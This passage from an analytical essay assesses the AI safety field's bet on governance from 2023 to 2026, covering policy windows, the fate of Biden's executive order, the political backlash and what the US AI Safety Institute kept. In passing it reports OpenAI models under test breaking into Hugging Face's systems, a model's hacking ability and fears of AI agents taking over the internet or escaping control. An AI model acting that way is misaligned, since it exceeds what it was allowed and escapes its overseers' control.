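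When timelines shortened, Open Philanthropy responded by paying more attention to technical research. In his March 2025 letter, Berger raised shorter timelines as a possible reason to spend the main donors' money significantly faster. He also called policy progress in 2024 disappointing and technical research increasingly fruitful, and announced a call, worth at least $40 million, for technical proposals. If short timelines had been the main motive for governance work, one would expect shorter timelines to have led to more of it.

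Interviews from the period give a broader but rough picture. *Big Picture AI Safety* draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about how the field might prevent a catastrophe. Eight stressed technical solutions and seven stressed regulation, while two others said they were unenthusiastic about regulation. Five of the eight who stressed technical solutions had safety tests in mind, which companies could run voluntarily or a regulator could use. Three wanted to slow AI development. One of them, Ben Cottier, gave a milder form of MIRI's argument. He wanted to buy time because he was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies and thought researchers would need to try many approaches.

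When asked about the field's mistakes, several of the experts named its past neglect of policy, and some named its advocacy of a pause. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and nobody from MIRI took part. But the complaint about neglect doesn't depend on any view about timelines. Someone who thought in 2023 that the field had wrongly ignored governments for a decade would want more governance work whether they expected AI in five years or thirty.

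Career advice is the hardest motive to trace. Open Philanthropy paid for career coaching, university groups and help with changing careers, and some people certainly moved into policy because of the advice they heard. A reader of MIRI's announcement predicted that the organisation would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. There is little sign of that discouragement across the field. MATS, a mentorship programme that Open Philanthropy funds, now trains more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year, and the number of safety preprints in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Advice may have changed who went into governance without making technical research any smaller than it would otherwise have been.

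Of these motives, demand from officials would have produced most of the shift by itself. If everyone in the field had believed in 2023 that dangerous AI was 25 years away, but ChatGPT had still alarmed politicians, Britain would still have wanted people who could test models and Senate staff would still have wanted briefings. Groups that had studied AI policy since the mid-2010s would almost certainly have agreed to help. The wish to make up for past neglect would also have moved people toward governance. Pessimism about alignment would not have been enough without short timelines, so MIRI would probably have stayed with research, and there would have been fewer calls for a pause.

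Short timelines may have had more influence on the kind of governance work people chose. Company promises and executive action are quick to obtain, which appeals to someone who thinks there are only a few years left. Someone who expected to have 25 years would have had more reason to spend the first five winning over both parties and the public.

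## The argument that the policy window was narrow, elite and fragile

Winning over both parties and the public takes years, and officials' interest in a new subject rarely lasts that long. Premise 3 is that the AI safety field made its gains during a short burst of interest, through a small circle of officials and experts, and premise 7 is that people should have seen the trouble coming. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst now at the foreign policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, has developed this criticism furthest, in one essay from December 2024 and another from 2025.

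### How policy windows open, and what outlasts them

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window in 1984, to explain why the US federal government takes up some problems and ignores others. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, summarise his theory as three "streams" that run separately:

- **Problems.** Officials' attention jumps to a problem, often after a dramatic event.
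- **Policies.** Specialists work on solutions for years, revising them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians.
- **Politics.** Officials gain the motive and the opportunity to act, perhaps because the public mood shifts or an election changes who holds power.

A window is the short period in which all three come together. Many open, but most close before anyone can use them. Because attention shifts faster than people can design good policy, successful advocates usually have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

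The events of 2023 fit this description fairly well. ChatGPT drew attention to the problem, policy groups already had proposals for testing models, and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Biden were willing to act. Congress was not ready to agree on a law, so advocates in Washington had a much better chance of success with the White House.

However, it is easy to call something a window after the fact. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that researchers apply Kingdon's framework loosely and define its terms inconsistently. The theory also doesn't imply that a window that closed in 2025 will stay closed. Commons Library's summary of Kingdon lists a change of administration among the things that can open one. Advocates in 2023 therefore knew at least one date, January 2025, when their prospects might change sharply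 for better or worse.

Kingdon set out to explain how governments come to act, which is a different question from whether their actions last. Four things help a policy survive a change of government:

- a statute, which a new president can't cancel without Congress;
- a budget, which pays for staff and gives some people a stake in the policy;
- a party that regards the policy as its own and will defend or restore it;
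- organised voters who would punish politicians for removing it.

The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, had all four, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017 even though they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. A policy can survive with fewer, particularly if nobody has much reason to attack it.

### Rules for abilities that did not exist yet

In the first essay, Leicht mainly argues that the window opened before AI models could do most of the things that worried the field, such as assisting large cyberattacks, making bioterrorism easier or escaping their users' control. For example, when Biden signed the order that included his reporting requirement, nobody had yet trained a model with enough computing power to cross the requirement's main threshold, according to *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). The Commerce Department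 was supposed to write a better definition of a dangerous model, but Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, told Henshall that experts did not know how to do this.

Leicht accepts that the evidence for the risks is strong. He doubts that it was enough reason to seek binding rules at that point, because doing so had two drawbacks.

The first was credibility. Advocates needed a vivid picture of danger to justify strict rules. Their organisations usually hedged their claims, but in short meetings and press coverage the caveats tended to be lost, and people remembered the worst scenarios. Leicht's example is AI-assisted pathogen design. Some decision makers came to think this danger was more urgent than the evidence justified, and when later studies suggested that current models posed limited biological risks, the advocates who had stressed it lost credibility.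 He feared that officials would then discount later, better-founded warnings.

The second problem was that regulating future technology burdens companies immediately, with reporting duties and paperwork, but brings its benefits late. If the rules work, they prevent something terrible years later, but nobody's life is visibly better in the meantime. That makes the rules unpopular and easy to attack. Leicht thinks the early fights also left the field with organised opponents and awkward allies, and he would have preferred to build up government institutions first.

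The point about costs and benefits applies to most preventive efforts, including flood defences and pandemic planning, so it can't be enough reason to wait. It is also weaker against Biden's reporting rule than against a licensing system, because the rule affected very few companies and let them release whatever they liked. But Leicht partly means perceived costs, and a light rule can still look like the start of heavy regulation.

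Events in 2026 partly tested the worry about credibility. The Trump administration had shown little patience with safety advocates, but it still acted that year over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. In an August interview with ChinaTalk, Leicht said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved because banks worried about cyber risk had contacted his department. The earlier warnings may still have damaged the advocates' reputation, since the people who got through to Bessent were bankers. But if people outside the field raise the alarm once a danger is concrete, lost credibility matters less than Leicht feared. This may not hold for dangers that banks have no reason to notice.

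### No voters, no party and an expensive agenda

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that the field gained access to politicians in 2023 because the politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Well-qualified safety advocates could do so and include their concerns about risk. Leicht's main example is Sunak, whose repeated meetings with prominent advocates preceded the Bletchley summit and Britain's AI Safety Institute.

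This approach depended on two conditions that its own success helped to end. The first was that politicians were willing to admit they knew little about AI. By 2025 they knew more, and often thought they knew more than they did, so an expert's briefing was less valuable to them. The second was that advocates seemed neutral. In 2023 an advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about the power of large technology companies. Two years later an aide could look up which side the same advocate had taken on California's Senate Bill 1047, and many Republicans already thought of AI safety as a Biden policy.

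Without privileged access, the field needed some other way to make politicians care. Leicht considers three and thinks it lacked all of them.

One is public support. Most people tell pollsters they want AI safety rules, but few rank AI safety among the issues that matter most to them. The field grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Leicht attributes the weak public support partly to that movement's early choice to persuade elites instead of the general public. He doesn't think the field should reverse that choice quickly, and in September 2025 he published a post titled "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*.

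A party can also sustain a cause, because issues in its platform usually get attention when it wins. AI safety was close enough to the Democrats for Republicans to punish it, but Democrats did not care enough to make it a priority. Leicht points out that no prominent Democrat had campaigned on the party's record of AI regulation, and few objected when Vance dismissed safety in Paris.

The last is what political writers call "Secret Congress", the tendency of the two parties to pass laws together on matters that attract little public attention. This works for policies with few downsides, but if a policy has large ones, one party can gain by making a public fight of it. Many safety proposals could look like the second kind to a politician in 2025, since opponents could portray them as slowing growth, helping China or adding regulation.

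This argument is mostly convincing about Washington in early 2025, but less so about the governance bet in general. Sunak's institute was a very elite project that began without a statute or a voting public behind it. Yet Leicht's own first essay describes Britain as an exception, where the new Labour government seemed to be keeping most of the Conservatives' commitments. Labour later renamed the institute but did not close it. An elite origin is therefore not enough to make a policy fragile. Whether the opposing party has a reason to undo the policy probably matters more.

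The European Union's AI Act is a statute, which makes it much harder to undo than an executive order. Leicht doubts the Act because it is unpopular in the member states most relevant to AI, and because Europe may have less influence as its share of the industry shrinks. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for the United States, especially for Biden's order.

### One signature

The order's reliance on executive power was an obvious weakness when Biden signed it. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* described this reliance as perhaps the order's defining feature, in contrast with Europe's legislation. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman and vice-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, welcomed the order, but MeriTalk quoted him as saying that the executive branch was limited in what it could do by itself and that Congress would need to act in the long term.

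An order Trump signed on inauguration day, a Monday, was enough to stop the work quickly. According to Eric Gastfriend of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Fortune (2025), agencies had already frozen AI policies begun under Biden when Trump issued his second order that Thursday.

Unlike Biden's order, Trump's first-term order on AI later became law, when Congress included it in the National AI Initiative Act (Axios, 2024). The comparison is not quite fair to Biden, because the Act mostly coordinates federal support for AI research and puts no duties on the companies developing AI, so it faced little opposition. A statute requiring companies to report their training plans would have been much harder to pass. In the summer of 2024, Time reported that Congress had more than 80 AI bills before it and that none was likely to pass soon.

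So advocates in October 2023 had to choose between a fragile executive order and, for the time being, nothing, because a durable law was not available. It would be unreasonable to criticise them for taking the order, though a critic can still ask whether they treated it as more secure than it was.

### What people could foresee in 2023

On 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed the order, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it if he won. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* also quotes him promising that "on day one" he would ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

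He was also a likely nominee. Later that month the Associated Press (2023) described him as far ahead of his rivals nationally and in Iowa, where the first contest was about a month away. Polls of a rematch with Biden were close. A reasonable person at the end of 2023 might have put the chance of a Trump presidency at around one half, the figure used for a political turn in the earlier worked example. The order would last less than fifteen months if Trump won, and probably more than five years if Biden did. At even odds, its expected life was a little over three years.

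The following summer, the Republican Party (2024) made the threat official, promising in its platform of 8 July to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called this an unsurprising backlash against making AI law by executive decree (R Street Institute, *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*). Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order at the White House, told Time that legislation would make AI policy much more stable.

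The field's dependence on a small circle in Washington was publicly known before the order. In mid-October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Advocates could tell from the article that outsiders might find their access suspicious. Such fellowships are a normal way to bring expertise into government, though, and the article did not show that a reversal was coming.

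People could therefore foresee that the order might not survive, but it was harder to foresee that the administration would become hostile to AI safety as a whole. Trump's complaints in Iowa and in the platform were about censorship, innovation and left-wing ideas, and he did not mention testing whether AI models could help with biological weapons. In July 2024, Time published a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to build it first. Such polls were a reason for optimism in mid-2024, but Leicht's distinction between agreeing with a policy and caring about it explains why they were a poor guide.

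Some informed people were optimistic even after the election. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who joined the Trump administration the following year, argued in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. He noted that Trump had himself expressed concerns about AI and was close to Elon Musk. He thought Biden had erred by attaching nearly every progressive priority to every policy, and that this had already turned many Republicans against AI safety. He described his essay as identifying an opportunity, not making a prediction.

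Ball's complaint fits Kingdon's theory. Cairney and Zahariadis note that chances for major change are rare and unpredictable, so many people try to attach their favourite solutions when one comes along. Biden's order looks like a product of that process, since it combined a few pages on dangerous models with many provisions on civil rights, workers and consumers. A narrower order would have given Republicans less to dislike, but Trump might still have cancelled it, since he cancelled 78 measures on his first day without discussing most of them.

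The election also can't explain everything, because interest was already fading under the Democrats. In a column republished by Financial Advisor (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that May 2024 would be remembered as the month the AI safety movement died. His main evidence was that a guidance document from Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and his working group stressed research funding and America's lead over China. Cowen wasn't neutral, since he had opposed the pause letter and welcomed the change, but he saw the shift six months before the election. Kraus describes a retreat across several democracies. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, offers several possible causes, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI.

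Premise 7 is therefore partly right. By December 2023, people could foresee about even odds of losing the order, but not how fast and broad the wider reversal would be. Much of the money and effort of 2023 had also been committed before Trump spoke in Iowa. The criticism is fairer when applied to 2024, when the field had more than a year's notice of a specific threat. Even then, the known risk of losing the order was a poor reason to abandon governance work and a better one to prepare for a Republican White House.

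### Whether the field could afford to wait

Leicht's case for patience depends on there being another chance, and he grants that it fails if 2023 was the only one. The disagreement can be put in simple terms. Suppose that:

- *a* is the chance that pushing now wins a lasting gain;
- *p* is the chance that a second window opens before AI becomes dangerous;
- *d* is the amount by which pushing now lowers the chance of success in that second window, through lost credibility and new opponents.

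If a lasting gain is worth the same in either window, pushing now is right when

*a* > *p* × *d*

If *a* is 10 percent and *d* is 20 percentage points, pushing now is the better choice only when the chance of a second window is below 50 percent. The table shows how different beliefs might lead to different answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Belief in 2023 about dangerous AI | Chance of a second window in time | Expected loss from pushing now | Push now? |
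|---|---|---|---|
| Two years away | 10% | 2 points | Yes |
| Five years away, no clear warning first | 30% | 6 points | Yes |
| Five years away, visible harms first | 70% | 14 points | No |
| Fifteen years away, no clear warning first | 60% | 12 points | No, narrowly |
| Fifteen years away, visible harms first | 95% | 19 points | No |

Short timelines alone don't settle whether to push early. Two people who both expect dangerous AI in five years can disagree about that if only one of them expects a frightening but survivable incident first. Such an incident matters less if timelines are long, because elections and changes in political mood would probably open another window over fifteen years anyway. The answer also depends on *d*, which could be negative if the first push mainly trains officials and makes the subject familiar. Pushing early would then be right whatever one believes about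 timelines.

Leicht has become less confident that there will be warnings. His 2024 argument assumed that danger would grow fairly smoothly. In the 2025 essay he wrote that a wake-up disaster was far from guaranteed, and that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". In August 2026 he told ChinaTalk that very few scenarios involve a gradual series of warnings. He is now closer to the people who thought they couldn't wait, at least about the assumption he had said mattered most.

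More recent events count against this argument. Mythos was a warning that came before any catastrophe, and the administration responded quickly. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a forum post from 2026, argues that the government's earlier inaction was weak evidence about its future behaviour, because AI had posed almost no danger until then. Companies responded too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the recent jump in what models could do had led OpenAI to support some bills it had previously declined to endorse.

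Another chance may come in Congress. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted a short window that would open when the new Congress takes office in January 2027 and close when presidential candidates begin to campaign late that year. He expected legislators to act mainly because they would feel they had to do something, which does not guarantee a good law. Some safety advocates have also become more patient. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the leading American groups in July 2026 as believing that they will get a better deal if they hold out.

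So the advocates who thought 2023 was their only chance were wrong, though they could not have known that the next warning would be a model good at hacking rather than a disaster. The second window came in time for someone who in 2023 expected dangerous AI in 2028, but too late for someone who expected it in 2025.

Events in 2026 also showed a problem with waiting. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the government overreacted to Mythos because it had not built enough capacity and expertise beforehand, and that the resulting system was designed too closely around cyberattacks. Giving defenders early access to a model makes sense when they can use it to find and patch software flaws. It would do much less against a model that could design new pathogens, because nobody can develop and stockpile vaccines for all of them before release. Governments that wait for a warning may therefore have too little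 time to prepare well for that danger, and may be badly prepared for a different one.

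## Whether safety advocacy provoked its own opposition

Advocates who push early may make enemies who work against them for years. Premise 5 is that this happened in AI policy, and that the opposition to AI safety would have been weaker or come later without the push of 2023 and 2024. If the effect was large, the governance bet did more harm than good.

Almost any attempt to regulate an industry creates opponents. California's Senate Bill 1047 prompted lobbying against it, but it also came to need only the governor's signature to become law. A critic therefore has to show that the push for regulation created opponents who remained active afterwards and blocked measures that would otherwise have passed.

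### Opponents in Silicon Valley

SB 1047 is the best evidence that safety advocacy provoked its own opposition. The bill gave companies and investors a concrete reason to organise because the governor might sign it. The opponents included OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement on extinction risk only a year earlier. Unlike the statement, the bill would have imposed duties on the company.

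Some of the hostility predated SB 1047. In November 2023, on the weekend after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!", short for "effective accelerationism", a play on "effective altruism". Fortune (2023) took the post as confirmation that he saw the crisis as a fight between accelerationists and "doomers", and traced the same tension back to how OpenAI's founders had set up the company. SB 1047 did not provoke the post, but earlier safety advocacy could have, since the pause letter had come out eight months before.

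Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, later helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* lists OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman as another contributor. It also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that non-profits tied to effective altruism backed some of the new state policies.

Premise 5 predicts this sequence, from state bills to organised donations. But these donors had large investments in AI and would have had a reason to fight any costly state law, including laws on hiring or children's safety that did not come from the AI safety field. The early fights probably led them to organise sooner, though it is much less clear that they would not have organised without them.

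### The "doomer industrial complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the opposition its best-known slogan, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". In November 2025 he argued on X that wealthy donors had used this complex to manufacture the American public's distrust of AI. His evidence, described in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), included work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, who had together spent more than $1 billion on efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Sacks also cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

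Donor spending is a weak explanation of public opinion. The $1 billion paid for research on the risk as well as efforts to reduce it, so it was not a publicity budget. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires discuss. If the donors had bought public opinion, the public would probably share their particular fears.

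The charge is better evidence of how the field made itself vulnerable than of whether it provoked its opposition. A small number of donors did pay for much of the work, which let Sacks present the funding as a plot. But he made the charge ten months after Trump revoked Biden's order, and Roytburg describes him as a long-standing opponent of regulating technology. He would probably have opposed AI safety rules whoever paid for the campaign.

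### The charge that advocates sped AI up

In his January 2025 essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor argues mainly that people who warned about superintelligent AI persuaded others to build it. This differs from premise 5, for which the essay is sometimes cited. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event run by the organisation that became MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped to found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor says he raised this danger with two leaders of the movement in 2013, and both thought it entirely plausible but gave no argument that the benefits would outweigh it.

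All of that happened long before the governance bet, but Landau-Taylor also expects that if advocates convince the US government that AI is too important to leave to companies, the government will pay for AI research itself, mainly for military purposes, and won't slow it down.

The record since then partly supports Landau-Taylor. Trump made AI dominance official policy, and Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* reports that his allies had prepared for "AI Manhattan Projects" during the campaign. But private companies still build the most capable models, and the officials who most want speed dismiss the warnings, so the warnings can hardly be why they want it. Landau-Taylor could answer that these officials accepted advocates' claims about AI's power and ignored those about its danger, but they would have learned about its power from ChatGPT anyway.

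Several people who replied to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* on LessWrong objected that it misread the strategy. One wrote that advocates mostly want to buy time for technical research, which accumulates even if institutions get worse. Another said that most policy groups wanted transparency, public money for safety research and the groundwork for international agreements, not a pause. A third estimated that the world spent $0.1 billion a year on safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, and argued that a government that cared about both could therefore multiply safety spending far more easily.

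The most revealing reply came from a commenter who largely agreed with the essay, and who wrote that the field had mostly kept away from governments until two or three years earlier because people worried about military uses. So at least some people had considered this way of doing harm before the bet, and the field went ahead anyway.

### Causes that did not depend on advocates

Opposition to AI safety also appeared where advocates had done little to provoke it. France's resistance to the EU's rules, Trump's mass cancellation of Biden-era orders and Vance's attack on European technology law seem to reflect industrial policy, partisanship and general hostility to regulation more than a reaction to safety advocacy.

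The administration's stated reason for its opposition is competition with China. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks equates calls for better safety infrastructure with giving up the race for AI dominance. Money is another reason. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports fear in the administration that any slowdown could bring down a stock market lifted by AI companies. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds that Trump can point to data centres and power plants as monuments to growth, and that technology executives compete for his attention. Basu judges that Trump has been an accelerationist from the start.

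The change of president also brought accelerationists into office. Fortune (2025) described the launch of Trump's AI action plan in July 2025 as a victory lap for the group, which Sacks now led in Washington. Its members had held similar views when they had less power.

These causes would probably have produced most of the political reversal even if the AI safety field had done no advocacy. A Republican administration with the same advisers, rivalry with China and investment boom would have had little reason to regulate. But the advocacy did link AI safety to Biden. Leicht observed that many Republicans had come to see it as a Biden policy, which helps to explain why Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the institute's name while keeping much of its work. Premise 5 is therefore a more plausible explanation of how the administration attacked AI safety than of why it wanted less regulation.

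### The warnings of September 2026

A more direct test came in 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies were among those giving the warnings. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies then endorsed finding ways to pace development. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that spread widely. That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman agreed and asked for government help with international coordination.

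Trump responded on Monday, 14 September, in posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and presented himself as the only guardrail AI needed. He also asked why the leaders of an industry would demand regulation that could bankrupt them, and grouped the warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

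Other officials targeted effective altruism specifically. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, who traced the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to strong-arm the military into submission.

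The warnings clearly provoked these attacks, and the link is much easier to see than in 2025 because only a few days separated them. But the warnings mostly roused people who were already opponents. Another response came on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the findings. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

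The accord is weak. Trump called it "morally binding", and it gives no regulator any new power. But two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, he put his name to outside audits because of that danger, or at least because voters were worried about it. An assessment that counts the attacks against the warnings should also count the accord in their favor.

### Who organised the attacks

The government organised some of the opposition itself. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. The memo placed Amodei at the foundation of effective altruism and accused the movement of caring more about shrimp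 than about families. Amodei denies being a member. This evidence is strong, since the administration's posts are public and the reporters obtained the memo.

The evidence that the AI industry coordinated the attacks is weaker. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets by keyword search and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a cult or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned, and their frequency jumped immediately afterwards. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future or other groups that oppose regulation.

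Johnston writes from the safety side, and his method can't by itself show that the attacks were coordinated. He chose accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. People who follow the same news will also post about it at the same time without any plan. Johnston also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype. His data do show that people with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation did much to spread the attacks.

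Critics of the field make nearly the same accusation in reverse. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support to the July letter from AI company employees. Wang links Guidelight to effective altruism through its leaders' past jobs and political donations, and Encode through its funders. One of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Wang also points out that a congressman introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" for powerful models two days after the companies disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic is among his largest sources of campaign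 contributions.

These ties matter because readers of an open letter have good reason to want to know who helped organise it. But the ties don't establish premeditation, because the advocates could not have planned for OpenAI's models to break into another company. In Kingdon's theory, successful advocates have a proposal ready when an alarming event happens. Wang's argument has the same gap as Johnston's, since people who share funders, friends and opinions often act together without a hidden plan.

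A more substantial objection came from Matthew Petti, who argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the safety movement is making AI less safe. In his view, AI companies and the "doomers" who criticise them share an almost religious belief in the coming of superintelligence, which leads both to favour keeping the technology in a few hands. He thought a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public knowing less about what AI can do and without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses.

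Petti's concern about concentrated power is reasonable and applies well to proposals that would let only a few approved organisations train advanced models. It is a poor objection to rules that make companies publish their safety plans or admit outside auditors, because the public would learn more under those rules. His article also suggests that industry money did not create all of the opposition. Libertarians would object to a government-backed monopoly however much Andreessen Horowitz spent, and advocates could win over some of them by choosing different policies.

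### Whether partisan conflict hurts a popular cause

Many people in AI safety have seen becoming a partisan issue as one of the worst things that could happen to the field. Forlini reports a fear that the attacks on effective altruism could destroy the emerging common ground on AI rules. The experience of conservative allies partly supports this fear. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, leads Humans First, a group that calls for careful regulation. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she was, knowingly or not, the conservative face of a movement started by effective altruists. Anthropic has also tried to distance itself from effective altruism, which suggests that the label is damaging.

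*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 30 November 2026) argues that this worry is mistaken once an issue is popular and prominent enough. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his federal crackdown in Minneapolis while Democrats were attacking him fiercely, because the policies were unpopular and the criticism hurt him. Republican attacks did not push Biden towards a looser border policy, which was already unpopular. When Bernie Sanders came out against a company's surveillance cameras, many people on the right agreed with him while insulting him. On this view, a popular position makes the politician who adopts it look better, and an unpopular politician does not make the position less popular. garrison concludes that advocates should want as many large audiences as possible, including partisan ones, and should fund groups on the right as well.

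An early test in New York fits this argument. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill, as its first target. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that the attack boosted his congressional campaign. However, he was running in a Democratic primary, where the hostility of a rich industry group is an asset, so the episode is little evidence of how Republican voters would react.

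Not all Republicans in Congress sided with Trump in September either. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes Senator Thom Tillis rejecting Trump's "hoax" framing and Senator Josh Hawley promoting a bill on government testing that he had written with a Democrat. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Sanders appeared at an AI event in Washington the day after Trump's posts. But House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fears overstated, and Tillis wanted the industry to take the lead in regulating itself.

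Climate change is the obvious counterexample. Most Americans have long told pollsters that they are concerned about it, but the two parties are far apart and federal policy swings with each change of president. Garrison could reply that his argument is about issues that decide how people vote, which climate change seldom does. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much AI matters to voters, and public concern about AI did rise in September, even as the administration attacked the people raising concerns.

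All of garrison's main examples involve a president's own policies, which he can drop as soon as they become too damaging. The argument is therefore fairly persuasive for advocates who want Trump to order a pause, but less so for those who want a statute, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and neither party usually has that many. Democrats could gain from a public fight over AI safety and still lack the Republican votes to pass a law.

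## What survived inside governments: institutes, testing and expertise

Congress passed no AI safety law in 2023 or 2024, so the governance bet's main gains in Washington were Biden's executive order and the US AI Safety Institute. Premise 4 is that the political reversal destroyed most of the bet's gains. That is plainly true of the executive order, because companies' duty to report on their training runs ended when Trump cancelled the order. The institute fared better, because although Trump's officials have renamed it twice and passed it over for some of the most important work, by May 2026 it had testing agreements with more companies than it ever had under Biden.

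### What the institute kept

The institute's name has changed most. It became CAISI in June 2025. Trump has since tried to rename artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) connects this effort with an executive order from September. By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses "SI" instead of "AI" throughout the centre's list of duties, but the blog and assessments still use the older abbreviation.

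The institute's duties have barely changed since the 2025 renaming. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the first renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission and a sign of bipartisan support. His group needed to work with the new officials, so he had a reason to be polite. But the list of duties mostly supports his view, except that it omits the danger of a model evading human control.

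The institute never had much money. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page with a machine-written summary, puts its initial budget at $10 million, less than a tenth of what Britain had set aside for its taskforce. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) mentions significant staff changes at the start of Trump's term. The centre kept or rebuilt some technical ability. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes a group of scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity, though the agency has an incentive to describe its own staff favourably.

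Access to models survived best. The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI kept them but later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The TRAINS Taskforce, which the old institute set up to bring together AI and national security experts from across the government, also continued. Its first members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce has kept expanding under CAISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

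### Mythos and the May agreements

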